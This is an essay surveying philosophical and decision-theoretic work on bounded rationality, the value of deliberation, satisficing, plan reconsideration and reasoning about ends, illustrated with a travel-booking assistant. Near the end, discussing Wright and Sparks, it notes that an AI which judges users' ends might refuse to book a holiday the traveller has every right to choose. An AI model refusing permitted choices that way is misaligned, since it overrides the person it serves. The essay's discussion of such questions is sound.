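Thinking can also turn up new options. In *Decision Theory and the Rationality of Further Deliberation* (2002), Igor Douven objected that Bayesian decision theory, the standard theory of probabilities and utilities, treats an agent's options as given and so leaves out features of the situation that matter when we judge the decision. Suppose the assistant finds two flights to Barcelona and books the better one without checking the trains, although a check would have taken a second and trains are often cheaper. The assistant chose correctly between the two flights, but it was careless not to look for a train. Douven argued that a theory could take account of such features and still be recognisably Bayesian. One simple way is to treat the search for a train as a computation that takes time and has some chance of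 improving the booking. We can then fault the assistant for skipping it.

*Bounded Rationality* treats overlooked options differently. Suppose someone walks along the highway because it does not occur to her to take the nicer route through the park. The park route was available and she would have preferred it, so she made a mistake by the ordinary standard, and the theory needs no revision to explain why. But the verdict would be the same if the park route were so obscure that looking for it would not have been worth the time. If we count the time and effort that searching takes, we can distinguish the careless walker from the sensible one.

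### The regress

Deciding whether to think also takes thought. Before the assistant could conclude that examining hotel B was worth up to 2, it had to estimate what B might be worth and how likely each value was. Making that estimate took effort, so perhaps the assistant should first have considered whether to make it, and before that, whether even considering this was worthwhile.

In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin (2000) uses this regress to argue that optimising is sometimes irrational. Herbert Simon, who pioneered the study of agents with limited time and computing power, had denied that a rational agent must optimise. Mongin thinks Simon still conceded too much by accepting optimising as one way of being rational.

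In his view, an infinite regress is harmless if every further round of thought endorses the decision the agent has already reached. It becomes a problem when each round overturns the previous round's decision.

In Mongin's example, a firm decides how much to produce at each possible wage. The most profitable output is, say, 100 units when wages are low and 60 when they are high. The firm pays programmers to run the rule that sets its output, and Mongin assumes that a rule with more possible results costs more to run. Once the firm counts this cost, the rule "100 if wages are low, 60 if they are high" is no longer optimal. When wages are low, "always 100" gives the same output for less money, and when they are high, "always 60" does. So the firm should use one constant rule at low wages and the other at high wages. But choosing between them according to the wage is itself a rule with two possible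 results, and the firm has not yet counted what that rule costs. Once it does, this rule is no longer optimal either, for the same reason. The problem recurs at every level because no calculation includes its own cost.

The firm's method fails to settle here, but if the two constant rules cost the same, the firm makes 100 units at low wages and 60 at high wages however far it takes the regress. Other assumptions about costs would change the output as well, since a firm whose programmers cost more than they add to its profits would do better to pick one output figure and keep to it. Mongin also points out that his example depends on the wage affecting costs at every level, and that the regress would otherwise look completely different.

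Defenders of optimisation have told Mongin that nobody reasons beyond a few levels anyway. He replies that this does not help an economist who claims that the firm optimises. A firm that optimises up to the third level and ignores the cost of doing so is presumably not optimising. To insist that it is, the economist must assume that the higher-level costs exist, which brings the regress back. Defenders also reply that every decision principle leads to a regress. Mongin agrees, but says that some of these regresses settle. The firm could optimise for two levels and then keep whatever rule it has. That routine may be inefficient, but further reflection on the same principle doesn't overturn it. Mongin presents his case as an argument that works if the burden of proof falls on the defenders of optimisation, not as an impossibility theorem.

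Stopping after a level or two seems sensible for an agent that has to act. The agent cannot work out where to stop without starting the regress again, but its designer could work it out beforehand.

### Judging the program

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose judging an agent's program rather than its individual acts or trains of thought, because the designer writes the program that produces them.

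Russell and Subramanian's argument starts from the failure of two other standards. The first, perfect rationality, requires an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility at every instant, which no real machine can compute outside very simple worlds. A chess program that searches every line to the end would eventually find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. The second comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1971 proposed maximising expected utility after subtracting the utility lost through deliberation. Russell and Subramanian read this as finding the best deliberation for each decision, and object that finding it is often harder than solving the original problem.

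A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine can run would do better on average in the environments that the agent will face. In symbols,

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine *M* can run, and *V* is the expected utility of running program *l* on that machine in the environments **E**. Any time the program spends thinking affects what happens in the environment, so *V* already includes the cost of delay. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results at tournament chess. Some program therefore always meets the standard. This also avoids the regress, because the program does not have to establish that its way of thinking is the best one. It only has to be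 the best one.

Russell and Subramanian prove their main results for a simple kind of agent. It has a set of ready-made decision procedures, each with a running time and a quality, meaning the expected reward of taking the action it recommends. The agent runs some of them in a fixed order and, when time is up, takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure that has finished. If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that can finish in time. If each second of running time instead reduces the reward by a fixed amount, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that reduction.

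The deadline may also be uncertain. In their example, it is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. An assistant might face a problem like this when choosing a seat on a flight that is about to sell out. If it runs only the slowest procedure, it has a 0.3 chance of finishing, so that program is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it runs the fastest procedure and then the middle one, it has a 0.5 chance of having to act between 2 and 7 seconds, with advice of quality 0.2, and a 0.3 chance of having to act later, with advice of quality 0.5. That program is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No other program does better, though running the middle procedure alone does equally well. The best programs either leave out the slowest procedure, which gives the best advice, or add it at the end, where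 it would never finish in time.

The paper gives algorithms that provably find the best order for several kinds of deadline. It then applies them to a simulated machine that reads postcodes and must route each letter before the next one arrives. The machine can use several neural networks, the slower ones being more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. It also held up better when the gaps between letters became less regular.

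These are very simple agents, and Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with a larger choice of programs. They therefore also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, once problems are complex enough, its worst results on a machine faster by some fixed factor are at least as good as those of any other program on the original machine. They prove that one program can have this property whatever the time pressure. It runs a series of programs, each designed for a deadline twice as long as the last, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. With the three procedures above, this program matches or beats the best sequence at every moment if its machine is four times as fast.

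The definition of bounded optimality does not count the effort of finding the program. The designer must still decide how long to look for a better one, so the regress has moved from the agent to the designer. That is an improvement, because the designer searches once for a program that may make millions of choices. But Mongin could raise the same question about the designer that he raises about the firm.

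### Stopping at good enough

Simon's own proposal was satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a preset standard, or aspiration level, and then taking it. The philosopher David Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, uses a cafeteria to compare satisficing with other ways of ending a search. A satisficer takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. An optimiser walks to the end of the line, or until she runs out of time, and takes the best meal she has seen. A subtler optimiser stops as soon as she judges that the likely gain from further search no longer justifies the time and effort. This stopping rule follows from the value of computation.

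Schmidtz concludes that satisficing and this subtler optimising are different rules even when they lead to the same choice. In the hotel example, a satisficer with an aspiration level of 10 books A at once, and needs to know only that A is worth 10. If examining B would cost 3, the subtle optimiser also books A at once, but she needs to know what B might be worth, how likely each value is and what it would cost to find out. If examining B cost 1, the optimiser would examine it and the satisficer still would not. Schmidtz also concludes that anyone who redescribes satisficers as optimisers credits them with calculations they don't perform and often couldn't.

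Yet he explains when satisficing is rational by appealing to optimising on a larger scale. Someone buying a house also has a career, a family and her health to think about. Getting the best possible house, which he calls a local optimum, could take so much time that her life as a whole went worse, so she does better to limit the search by setting either a time limit or an aspiration level. He thinks an aspiration level works well when she knows exactly what she wants and when the difference between the satisfactory and the best matters little, as with toothpaste. Finding the exact point at which comparing toothpastes stops being worthwhile would itself take information that isn't worth gathering. A colleague of his listed the features he wanted in a house, resolved to buy the first one with 85 per cent of them, and bought the first house he saw because it scored 85 per cent.

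Separating procedures from standards largely resolves the dispute. Satisficing is a different procedure from maximising expected utility, but it can be the best way to meet the standard of maximising expected utility. Russell and Subramanian prove something close to this. Their program with doubling deadlines cannot always determine when to stop, because that depends on how much delay reduces utility. If this is known in advance, someone can do the optimising needed to calculate a suitable aspiration level and give it to the program. The program will then satisfice by stopping at the first result that reaches that level, and it will be asymptotically bounded-optimal.

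Philosophers still disagree about whether an agent that has ranked all its options can reasonably choose a lower one because it is good enough. Michael Slote defends sometimes doing so, partly because people who always try to get the most out of a situation make themselves anxious. Schmidtz finds it hard to see the point of taking less once the search is over. He thinks Slote's point about anxiety counts only against local optimising. This seems right, since someone who cares about her peace of mind can weigh its loss against what she would gain.

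### Reopening a settled plan

An assistant that has booked a traveller's flight could compare it with every new offer until she leaves for the airport. Most of that effort would be wasted, but an assistant that never looked again would miss the occasional bargain. In the late 1980s the philosopher Michael Bratman and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack designed an artificial agent that uses its intentions to limit its thinking. Once it has settled on a plan, it ignores incompatible options unless a separate check, the filter override, lets one through. The agent then deliberates about that option and may still reject it.

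Their design left the content of the check open. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani's one firm requirement is that the check must use much less computation than deliberation, since otherwise the agent might as well deliberate afresh each time. The check will therefore sometimes be wrong about what deliberation would conclude, because a check that used so little computation and was always right would make deliberation unnecessary.

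Researchers have tested several checks for when to reconsider in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes keep appearing. Pollack and Ringuette had the agent reconsider whenever a new hole was worth more than its current target by a set number of points. This check works only where points are what matters. Kinny and Georgeff had agents reconsider at fixed intervals. Agents that never reconsidered before finishing a task did best when the grid changed slowly, and those that reconsidered at every step did best when it changed very fast. Cariani thinks an agent should respond to what has changed, not just to the passage of time.

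Having the agent reconsider whenever a new option is sufficiently more desirable overall, not just worth more points, would save almost no computation, because working out overall desirability is what deliberation does. Schut and colleagues instead had the agent estimate the value of deliberating, an approach similar to estimating the value of computation. To limit the computation this required, they used rough proxies, such as the agent's average distance from the grid's squares, divided by the estimated number of new holes. Cariani doubts that these numbers are good estimates of desirability, and sees little reason to describe comparing them as reasoning about reasoning.

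His own rule looks at the separate factors that make an option desirable, such as price or travel time, and uses only those that the agent can assess at almost no cost. He calls these the known determinants of desirability. The agent should reconsider if an alternative beats the current plan by more than a threshold on at least one of them:

$$d_i(\text{alternative}) - d_i(\text{current}) > \tau_{d_i}$$

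Here $d_i$ scores an option on factor *i*, and $\tau_{d_i}$ is the threshold for that factor. The agent compares an option only with the part of its plan that serves the same purpose, so it would compare a new flight with the flight it has booked, not with the hotel.

Suppose the assistant has settled on the two-hour flight to Barcelona for €90, and its thresholds are €30 and one hour. If a seven-hour train for €50 appears, the assistant deliberates again because the train is €40 cheaper, and may well decide that the saving is not worth five more hours of travel. Then a flight appears that costs €75 and takes an hour and a half. It is €15 cheaper and half an hour shorter than the chosen flight, but both differences are below the thresholds, so the assistant ignores it.

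The second result is awkward because the new flight is better in every respect the assistant can see. Cariani allows designers to add factors, so they could include a combined one that converts time into money. But the more such factors they add, the closer the check comes to full deliberation. He doesn't explain how to set the thresholds, and he says someone still needs to compare the rule with its rivals in simulations. Bounded optimality suggests doing both by trying many thresholds in the conditions the assistant will face and keeping those with the best average results, counting missed bargains and time spent reconsidering.

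### How much expected utility can explain

If thinking counts as an act, expected utility can explain much of the purpose of deliberation, including why an agent should investigate an uncertain option, look for new ones, stop looking, or leave a plan alone. As *Bounded Rationality* argues, expected utility even predicts that agents with limited computing power should use habits and rules of thumb, which people often present as alternatives to it. A musician, for example, would ruin a performance by trying to calculate the expected utility of each possible next note.

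The chapter further suggests that agents can save effort by adjusting their utilities. If an agent values doing what it is told, or dislikes changing its plans, then obeying orders or sticking to a plan will reliably maximise its expected utility with little thought. This explanation is too easy if we may add a utility for any habit an agent has, because every habit is then optimal. It is more convincing when the habit serves something the agent already wanted, as keeping to a travel plan serves a traveller who wants to arrive.

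None of this helps an agent decide what to want. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, part of the problem the designer has to solve. Mongin restricts his argument to instrumental rationality, and Cariani assumes that the agent already has a measure of desirability to divide into factors. The definition of the value of a computation needs a similar assumption, because it subtracts the value of choosing now from the value of choosing later, which makes sense only if both are on the same scale. In the hotel example, thinking reveals how well B serves purposes the traveller already has. If, while thinking, she came to care more about a sea view than about her meetings, the 10 she started with and the 14 she ended with would measure different things.

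## Working out ends while choosing means

A traveller asks her assistant to plan a good holiday. The assistant can look up prices and timetables, but it cannot search for the best means until it has some idea of what a good holiday would be. Several philosophers argue that people usually work out ends like this while they look at the available means. If so, an agent that takes its ends as given leaves out a large part of ordinary practical reasoning.

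### Aristotle on deliberation

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor, for example, deliberates about how to heal a patient, not whether to. This resembles expected utility theory, in which reasoning starts from a given utility function.

The title of the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's essay *Deliberation is of Ends* contradicts Aristotle's claim that we do not deliberate about ends. On this view, someone with a single, definite end faces only a technical problem, which she could hand to an expert. She has something to deliberate about when her end is too vague to tell her what to do, or when the means to it affect other things she cares about.

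Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, reinterprets Aristotle. The Greek phrase that translators render as "means" covers whatever is "toward the end". That includes things that cause an end, as a cloak keeps a cold person warm or a drug relieves pain. It also includes parts of the end. Swimming in a lake, for example, is part of a good holiday and not merely a cause of it. An agent needs some idea of what an end consists of to look for its parts, so deliberating about what is toward the end can include deliberating about the end itself. Wiggins takes Aristotle to hold that specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem, and a task for practical wisdom.

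A companion essay, *Weakness of Will, Commensurability, and the Objects of Deliberation and Desire* (Wiggins, 1980), describes Aristotle's examples of practical reasoning as pairs of premises, one about what is good and one about what is possible. The traveller might think a rest would be good, then learn that a direct train runs to a village on a lake. From the second premise she learns how to get a rest, and she may also get an idea of what a rest could be.

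Scholars still disagree about what Aristotle meant. Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?*, replies to Wiggins that Aristotle can have a single highest end without reducing ethics to universal rules, because particular circumstances would still affect how anyone achieved it. If that is right, an agent could need a great deal of judgement to act well, yet never deliberate about its highest end. The point about parts does not settle the philosophical question by itself either, because philosophers often count the parts of an end, such as playing one bar of a sonata, among the means to it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

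### Making a vague end definite

Suppose the assistant turns "a good holiday" into a fixed score. It doubles the hotel's star rating, adds the average hours of sunshine a day, and subtracts one point for every €100 of the price.

| | Stars | Hours of sun | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach resort | 4 | 10 | €900 | 9 |
| City hotel | 5 | 6 | €800 | 8 |
| Village guesthouse | 2 | 7 | €400 | 7 |

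The assistant books the resort. It could study the village for hours and learn how quiet it is, but the village would stay at 7 because the score does not include quiet. More thinking can correct the table's entries or add rows, but it cannot add a column for quiet.

Now suppose the assistant treats the meaning of "good" as unsettled. While looking up trains to the airport, it notices that one line continues to the village. The traveller has mentioned that she has slept badly for months, is saving for a flat and hates flying. This leads the assistant to a more definite end that suits all of these, a quiet week somewhere she can reach by rail. Judged by that end, the resort with its airport transfers and late-night music is hardly a good holiday, and the star ratings no longer matter much, so the assistant proposes the village.

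Henry Richardson (1994) calls this step specification. He argues that we can determine our ends rationally, and treats specification as an alternative both to deducing what to do from a rule and to finding means to an end. On his account, roughly, every way of achieving the more definite end must also be a way of achieving the vaguer one, and the added details must be relevant to it. "A quiet week by a lake" can specify "a good holiday". "A week of unpaid overtime" fails the first condition because it isn't a holiday, and "a good holiday that starts on an odd-numbered date" fails the second because the date has nothing to do with what makes a holiday good.

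The traveller cannot deduce "a quiet week by a lake" from "a good holiday", since a week of museums would also specify that end. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson holds that a specification is rational, rather than arbitrary, if it fits the agent's other ends, such as sleeping better and saving for a flat. He then extends the account to ultimate ends, first within Aristotle's ethics and then within Kant's, to show that the method doesn't depend on accepting Aristotle's list of what matters.

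Fit rules out many options but leaves two gaps. The traveller might find that a week at her sister's house fits her other ends as well as the village does, and she would then need further judgement to choose between them. She could also make almost any holiday fit by giving up whichever end was in the way, such as saving for the flat. To use fit as a test, she has to hold some ends steady while she adjusts the others, and fit alone doesn't determine which ones to hold steady.

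Looking at what is available can also mislead the traveller. The fox in Aesop's fable cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. An assistant that redefined "good" to match whatever it found first would make a similar mistake, because any holiday it found would then count as good. One check is whether the traveller would still want quiet if the resort became as cheap and as easy to reach as the village. If so, she has learned something from the search about what she wants, but if she would drop quiet at once, it was only a consolation for not getting the resort.

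### Ends that call for other ends

Specification starts with an end the agent already has, however vague. But someone may have no end of the relevant kind and want one. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, describes Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She decides on surgery, goes to medical school, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her original aim a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends.

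Schmidtz argues that Kate's career is not only a means to settling on a career, though that seems to follow, because choosing an end is different from pursuing it. Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, but she can now pursue it because she cares about surgery. He also gives himself as an example, since he may have cultivated a love of writing because it would help him get a university job, and still want to write after he retires.

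If Kate had become a surgeon only for prestige and then stopped wanting prestige, she would have lost her reason to operate. But when she settles on surgery, she achieves her aim of settling on a career, so she no longer needs to pursue that aim and still has her reasons for doing surgery. She may also go on valuing having a career. Schmidtz compares this to a parked car, which is valuable to its owner all along but which the owner would chase only if the brake failed and it rolled downhill.

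This shows how someone can choose a final end rationally without any new kind of reasoning. Schmidtz does not claim that this always happens. Some people pursue their careers only for money, and others are gripped by an end they never chose. Most of us also have ends we did not choose, such as surviving and being good at what we do. We need a reason to reject such ends but not to keep them, so they give us a fairly stable basis for judging the ends we are considering adopting.

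The traveller might have a maieutic end too. Suppose she wants a hobby and takes up birdwatching because the village is next to a marsh. A year later she gets up at dawn because she wants to see a heron, and no longer because she wants a hobby. An assistant with a fixed score could count birdwatching only as a way to satisfy her wish for a hobby.

### What the means reveal about the end

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that we cannot judge an end before we consider the means to it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he illustrated this with a comic tale by Charles Lamb, in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. Whenever they want it again, they build a house, put pigs in it and set it on fire. Dewey argued that this would not be absurd if ends had value apart from the means to them.

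An expected-utility maximiser would not burn the house down either, since it would subtract the loss of the house from the pleasure of the meal. It would conclude that the meal is not worth the loss, but would still value the meal as much as before. Dewey made the stronger claim that what the means require can change our assessment of the end itself.

A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps to separate the two claims. Someone has reason to improve a college's policies, but every change needs unanimous approval, and the only way to get it is to kill an old don who opposes all change. Having to kill him is a strong reason not to pursue the improvement, but it is not evidence that better policies would be worth less than she thought.

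Now suppose the traveller says she wants to learn to surf and finds a course, but keeps putting off paying €200 for lessons that start at six in the morning. Perhaps surfing matters less to her than she believed. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) accepts that reluctance to take the means is sometimes evidence of a good reason to abandon the end. But it can also come from weakness of will, in which case she should book the course. She can't tell which it is from her reluctance alone.

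Dewey also had an answer to the worry that if the end is open to question, nothing is left to judge it by. He thought that deliberation starts from a "problematic situation", which Beardsley, quoted in Rachels's *Hedonic Value* (1998), describes as one where certain ends are in grave doubt. Other ends can remain settled, so the traveller can question whether she wants to surf while taking for granted that she wants to sleep.

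### The instrumentalist objection

Instrumentalists hold that reason can assess how well an agent pursues its ends, but not the ends themselves. They can accept everything that happens in the story of the village and still say that the traveller's ends never changed, because she wanted a quiet week all along and the search revealed it.

Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines desire in a way that supports this reply. Roughly, a person desires something if thinking of it fully and vividly would please her. She need not be thinking of it now, just as a plumber concentrating on a dripping tap still cares about his children. Fehige suggests refinements, such as asking how she would respond when sober, awake and undisturbed. By this definition, the traveller desired a quiet week by a lake before she heard of the village, because picturing one would have pleased her.

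Expected utility theory can then describe the whole episode. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the traveller wants excitement and a 0.4 chance that she wants rest. If she wants excitement, the resort is worth 9 to her and the village 3; if she wants rest, the resort is worth 4 and the village 10. The resort's expected utility is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7, and the village's is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8.

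The assistant shows her both, and she asks for more pictures of the village. If someone who wants rest would do this with probability 0.9, and someone who wants excitement with probability 0.15, the chance that she wants rest rises to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.15} = 0.8$$

The village is now worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.6 and the resort 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the assistant books the village. Its end is still to give the traveller what she wants, and it has only learned more about what that is. It can also use her reluctance to pay for surfing lessons as evidence in the same calculation, which covers much of Dewey's point too.

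The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed designing AI systems that work out their ends while choosing means. *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) summarises his reasoning. A machine with a fixed objective is dangerous because people can seldom state their objectives precisely enough, as King Midas discovered when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Russell's machine would pursue people's objectives without being certain what they are, so it would have a reason to ask.

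Some desires, like Kate's for surgery, seem new. The instrumentalist can treat acquiring such a desire as a means to a higher end, such as satisfaction. In *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, Hills describes a more modest version of the objection, on which reflection can produce new desires, but only from motives the agent already has. For example, someone who enjoys variety might realise on reflection that she prefers chess to checkers. This version gives up the claim that every desire was there beforehand, but still denies that reason could lead someone to an end unconnected with anything she already cared about.

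### Whether the preference was already there

Whether deliberation only uncovers existing preferences, as the instrumentalist claims, depends on what a preference is. The instrumentalist is probably right in the simplest case. A tired person who sees a picture of a quiet lake and says "that's what I want" has most likely discovered something about herself.

Wedgwood argues in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* that a person can prefer one prospect to another only if she represents both in her mind. That takes some mental effort, so a finite mind cannot have infinitely many preferences. The traveller could not have preferred the village to the resort before she had any idea of the village. She was at most disposed to prefer it, and Wedgwood thinks such a disposition differs from a preference as being soluble differs from dissolving.

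Fehige's definition counts the disposition as a desire, so on this point the two disagree partly about words. The dispute has more substance when a person's response depends on how she deliberates. Suppose the traveller would come to care about sunshine, and judge the village by it, if she pictured the resort first, but would come to care about quiet if she pictured the village first. She had both dispositions from the start, and neither is obviously the preference that deliberation uncovered. Fehige could add a rule about the order in which she should picture things, and he openly adjusts his definition to fit its role in a theory of rational choice. But someone would have to defend the rule as a good way to deliberate, and deliberation would do more than reveal what was already there.

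The calculation about rest and excitement has a similar limit. It began with a list of the things the traveller might want and a utility for each holiday on each hypothesis. If nobody had thought to list rest, no answer she gave could have raised its probability. The assistant would first have had to extend the list, and updating on her responses provides no method for doing that.

The appeal to satisfaction has another problem. If satisfaction is a particular feeling, people plainly pursue other things too, as Kate does when she operates. If it means getting whatever one turns out to want, every choice counts as pursuing it, just as every behaviour fits some utility function. An assistant aiming at the traveller's satisfaction in this second sense would still have to work out what would satisfy her.

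### Ends that stay vague

An instrumentalist does not have to defend expected utility. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, leaves the question of whether basic ends are rational to another theory. If he wants to build a monument to the philosopher Jakob Fries in his garden, a theory of instrumental rationality should assess only whether he pursues this end coherently and efficiently. But he thinks decision theory fails even at this narrower task when the end is vague.

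His example is someone who listens to the radio while baking a cake. She enjoys the programme, and one more millisecond of listening doesn't affect whether the cake turns out acceptably, so at each moment she prefers to listen a little longer. If she always acts on that preference, she never finishes the cake. An assistant could fail to book anything in the same way, since looking at one more guesthouse will hardly ever spoil a holiday.

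Tenenbaum thinks there is no best moment to stop, when a little more radio is no longer worth the small loss to the cake. The agent's end of baking a cake leaves open how good the cake has to be and how late it can be ready, so no exact moment is the last acceptable one. She is rationally permitted not to do what she most prefers at a given moment, and she must use that permission at some point. She can therefore act rationally at every moment and still act irrationally over the whole afternoon. Tenenbaum concludes that she should aim for a good enough cake and enough radio, because no combination is best. The usual argument for satisficing relies on limited time or computing power, but his would apply even to an agent without those limits.

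Expected-utility theorists can answer that her preferences are not transitive, and that she ought to decide more precisely how good a cake she wants. Tenenbaum regards that as telling her what to care about, which decision theorists say their theory does not do. They allow an agent to prefer destroying the university to scratching its finger, so he sees no reason for them to forbid a vague end. The argument shows only that she can pursue an end rationally without first giving it a utility function, not that she should revise her ends.

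### Goodness instead of preference

Wedgwood thinks that a rational agent maximises expected goodness rather than the satisfaction of its preferences. He argues for this by considering what "prefer" could mean.

If preferring one thing to another means liking it more, preferences need not form a consistent ranking. Someone can like a companion's wit but dislike his callousness, and so both like and dislike the idea of spending an evening with him, without being irrational.

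If preferring means choosing, preferences depend on what else is on offer. When the traveller is offered only the Lisbon and Barcelona trips, she may regard both as eligible. If she is also offered the Lisbon trip with €10 off, she rules out the full-price Lisbon trip, because the discounted one is better, but keeps Barcelona. She now prefers Barcelona to full-price Lisbon in the sense of choice, although she did not before. No fixed assignment of utilities can represent both situations. Redescribing the Lisbon trip as a different option in each situation does not help, because the theorem that supplies the utilities requires the same outcomes to appear in many different lotteries.

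The remaining possibility is that a preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another. Wedgwood considers someone who thinks that A is probably very slightly better than B, but that if not, B is dramatically better. She should choose B, even though she thinks A is probably better, because she is guided by how good she expects each option to be. These expectations satisfy the consistency axioms, but her beliefs about goodness already explain the choice, so preference plays no part in it.

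On this view, when the traveller finds the village, she can learn that a quiet week would be good, not merely that she wanted one. She might also be wrong that it would be good. Wiggins similarly reads Aristotle as holding that we wish for things because we think them good, not the other way round.

Wedgwood keeps the idea of maximising an expectation, so his argument counts much more against an interpretation of the formula than against the formula itself. An instrumentalist could keep the arithmetic of the holiday example and give up only the claim that the numbers measure preference. It is hard to say what they measure instead. Wedgwood notes that, for any ordinary kind of good, an agent may reasonably take 100 units for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201. He therefore posits a special kind of goodness, "choiceworthiness", whose expectation it is rational to maximise. Choiceworthiness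 sometimes ranks options only partially, and the ranking can change when a new option appears. He says a full account of it needs much more work. Until someone supplies one, an assistant could not use it to compare the resort with the village.

Wright and Sparks apply a similar view to AI. They welcome Russell's proposal as a step away from fixed objectives, but they think a machine should also assess which ends are good, since people sometimes want things that are not worth having. They suggest that this would also better explain why a machine should be uncertain about its ends. They do not ask for a machine with moral autonomy in Kant's sense, but theirs would still need a way to recognise good reasons, and its mistakes about them could do harm. Russell's assistant might book a holiday that the traveller wants but later regrets. A machine that assesses ends might prevent that, but it might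 also refuse to book a holiday that she has every right to choose.

### One kind of reasoning or two

Raz argues that the same standards govern reasoning about means and reasoning about ends. He therefore rejects the idea that reasoning about means is straightforward while reasoning about ends is mysterious, which gives instrumentalism some of its appeal.

He begins by arguing that if an action is worth doing, and no better reason counts against it, we have reason to do what makes it possible, whether or not we have made it our end. Annabel cares only about her career, so feeding her two-year-old child is not one of her ends. She still has reason to feed the child, and therefore reason to buy food. But a man who makes it his end to murder someone does not gain a reason to buy poison by doing so.

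Yet people do go wrong when they ignore the means to their own ends. Raz imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows that she must first make an offer, and has no intention of making one. He says the fault lies in how she is functioning as an agent. But the faults that lead people to neglect means, such as weakness of will and chronic indecision, also lead them to neglect ends. A teacher who believes he should care about teaching well but doesn't is weak in the same way as one who cares but cannot bring himself to comment on his students' essays. Raz concludes that no separate set of standards applies to reasoning from ends to means.

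Having an end still makes a difference on his account. Buying a rare stamp may be worthwhile for a collector even if it is pointless for most people. But the collector's end gives her a reason to buy the stamp only if collecting is worth doing. This fits Schmidtz's story about Kate, who acquires new reasons once she has settled on surgery, though that story does not require the end to be worth pursuing.

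Raz's argument is least likely to persuade a committed instrumentalist, because he assumes that some things are worth doing apart from their consequences and that their value gives everyone a reason. It works better against someone who sees no problem with reasoning about means but asks what could justify reasoning about ends. The argument also concerns creatures that can reason about their ends. Raz accepts that many animals pursue ends they cannot question. The assistant with the fixed score is in much the same position, so it can reason only about means.

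### What counts as the better holiday

Suppose the assistant books the village. If the traveller could have pictured both weeks fully beforehand, she would have preferred the resort. But after a few days by the lake, she sleeps well for the first time in months, comes to care about quiet, and is glad she went.

Instrumentalists judge the booking by her original ends, including any she had not recognised. If those ends favoured the resort, the assistant made a mistake, however pleased she is now. Tenenbaum also uses this standard but allows the ends to be vague, so more than one holiday might have been acceptable.

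Richardson also starts from her original ends, because a specification has to be a way of achieving the vague end and has to fit her other ends. Her wish for a good holiday does not favour either the resort or the village, but her wishes to sleep better and save money favour the village. Richardson and the instrumentalist could agree on the standard and still disagree about the booking, if one judges it by how she would have responded to the two weeks and the other by what her ends as a whole support.

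Schmidtz's account requires a different standard at each stage. The woman's original ends determine whether it was rational to take up birdwatching, and her revised ends determine how well she pursues it afterwards. Dewey relies more on revised ends because he expects an agent's view of what is worth having to change as it considers the means and sees how things turn out. On his view, her gladness therefore counts in favour of the village, although a choice can easily pass a test based on revised ends.

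Wedgwood, Raz, and Wright and Sparks appeal to a standard independent of what the agent wants before or after choosing. By that standard, the village was the better choice if rest was in fact better for her than a week at the resort.

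## Formal models in which goals are part of the answer

An agent that works out its goals while considering how to achieve them needs a procedure for doing so. Philosophers who recommend this kind of deliberation seldom supply one, but two formal models do. In deliberative coherence, the agent accepts or rejects goals and actions together, so it may drop a goal in reaching a decision. In reason-based choice, the agent has a fixed ranking of combinations of properties, but the properties that matter to it can change, and its preferences change with them.

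### Plans that fit together

Thagard and Millgram (1995), in *Inference to the Best Plan*, tell a joke about Howard, a decision theorist who can't decide whether to accept an offer from Harvard. A philosopher tells him to calculate his expected utility. "Come on, Ernest," he replies. "This is serious." Thagard and Millgram think that people like Howard choose whole plans, meaning sets of actions and goals that fit together, and that they may revise some of their goals along the way. Their theory has six principles:

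- Symmetry: if one action or goal coheres with another, the second also coheres with the first.
- Facilitation: actions that together help to achieve a goal cohere with that goal and with each other. The more actions the goal requires, the weaker the coherence.
- Incompatibility: two actions or goals are strongly incoherent if the agent cannot combine them, and weakly incoherent if combining them is difficult.
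- Goal priority: some goals are desirable for reasons that have nothing to do with coherence, such as biological need.
- Judgement: how well actions and goals fit together can depend on the agent's factual beliefs.
- Decision: the agent decides by assessing the overall coherence of a set of actions and goals.

Facilitation usually works in only one direction. A week in a cottage helps the traveller rest, but resting doesn't help her get to the cottage. Because coherence is symmetric, an action that is already available can count in favour of a goal. For instance, someone who likes to run every day may take up the goal of running a marathon because it suits what she already does.

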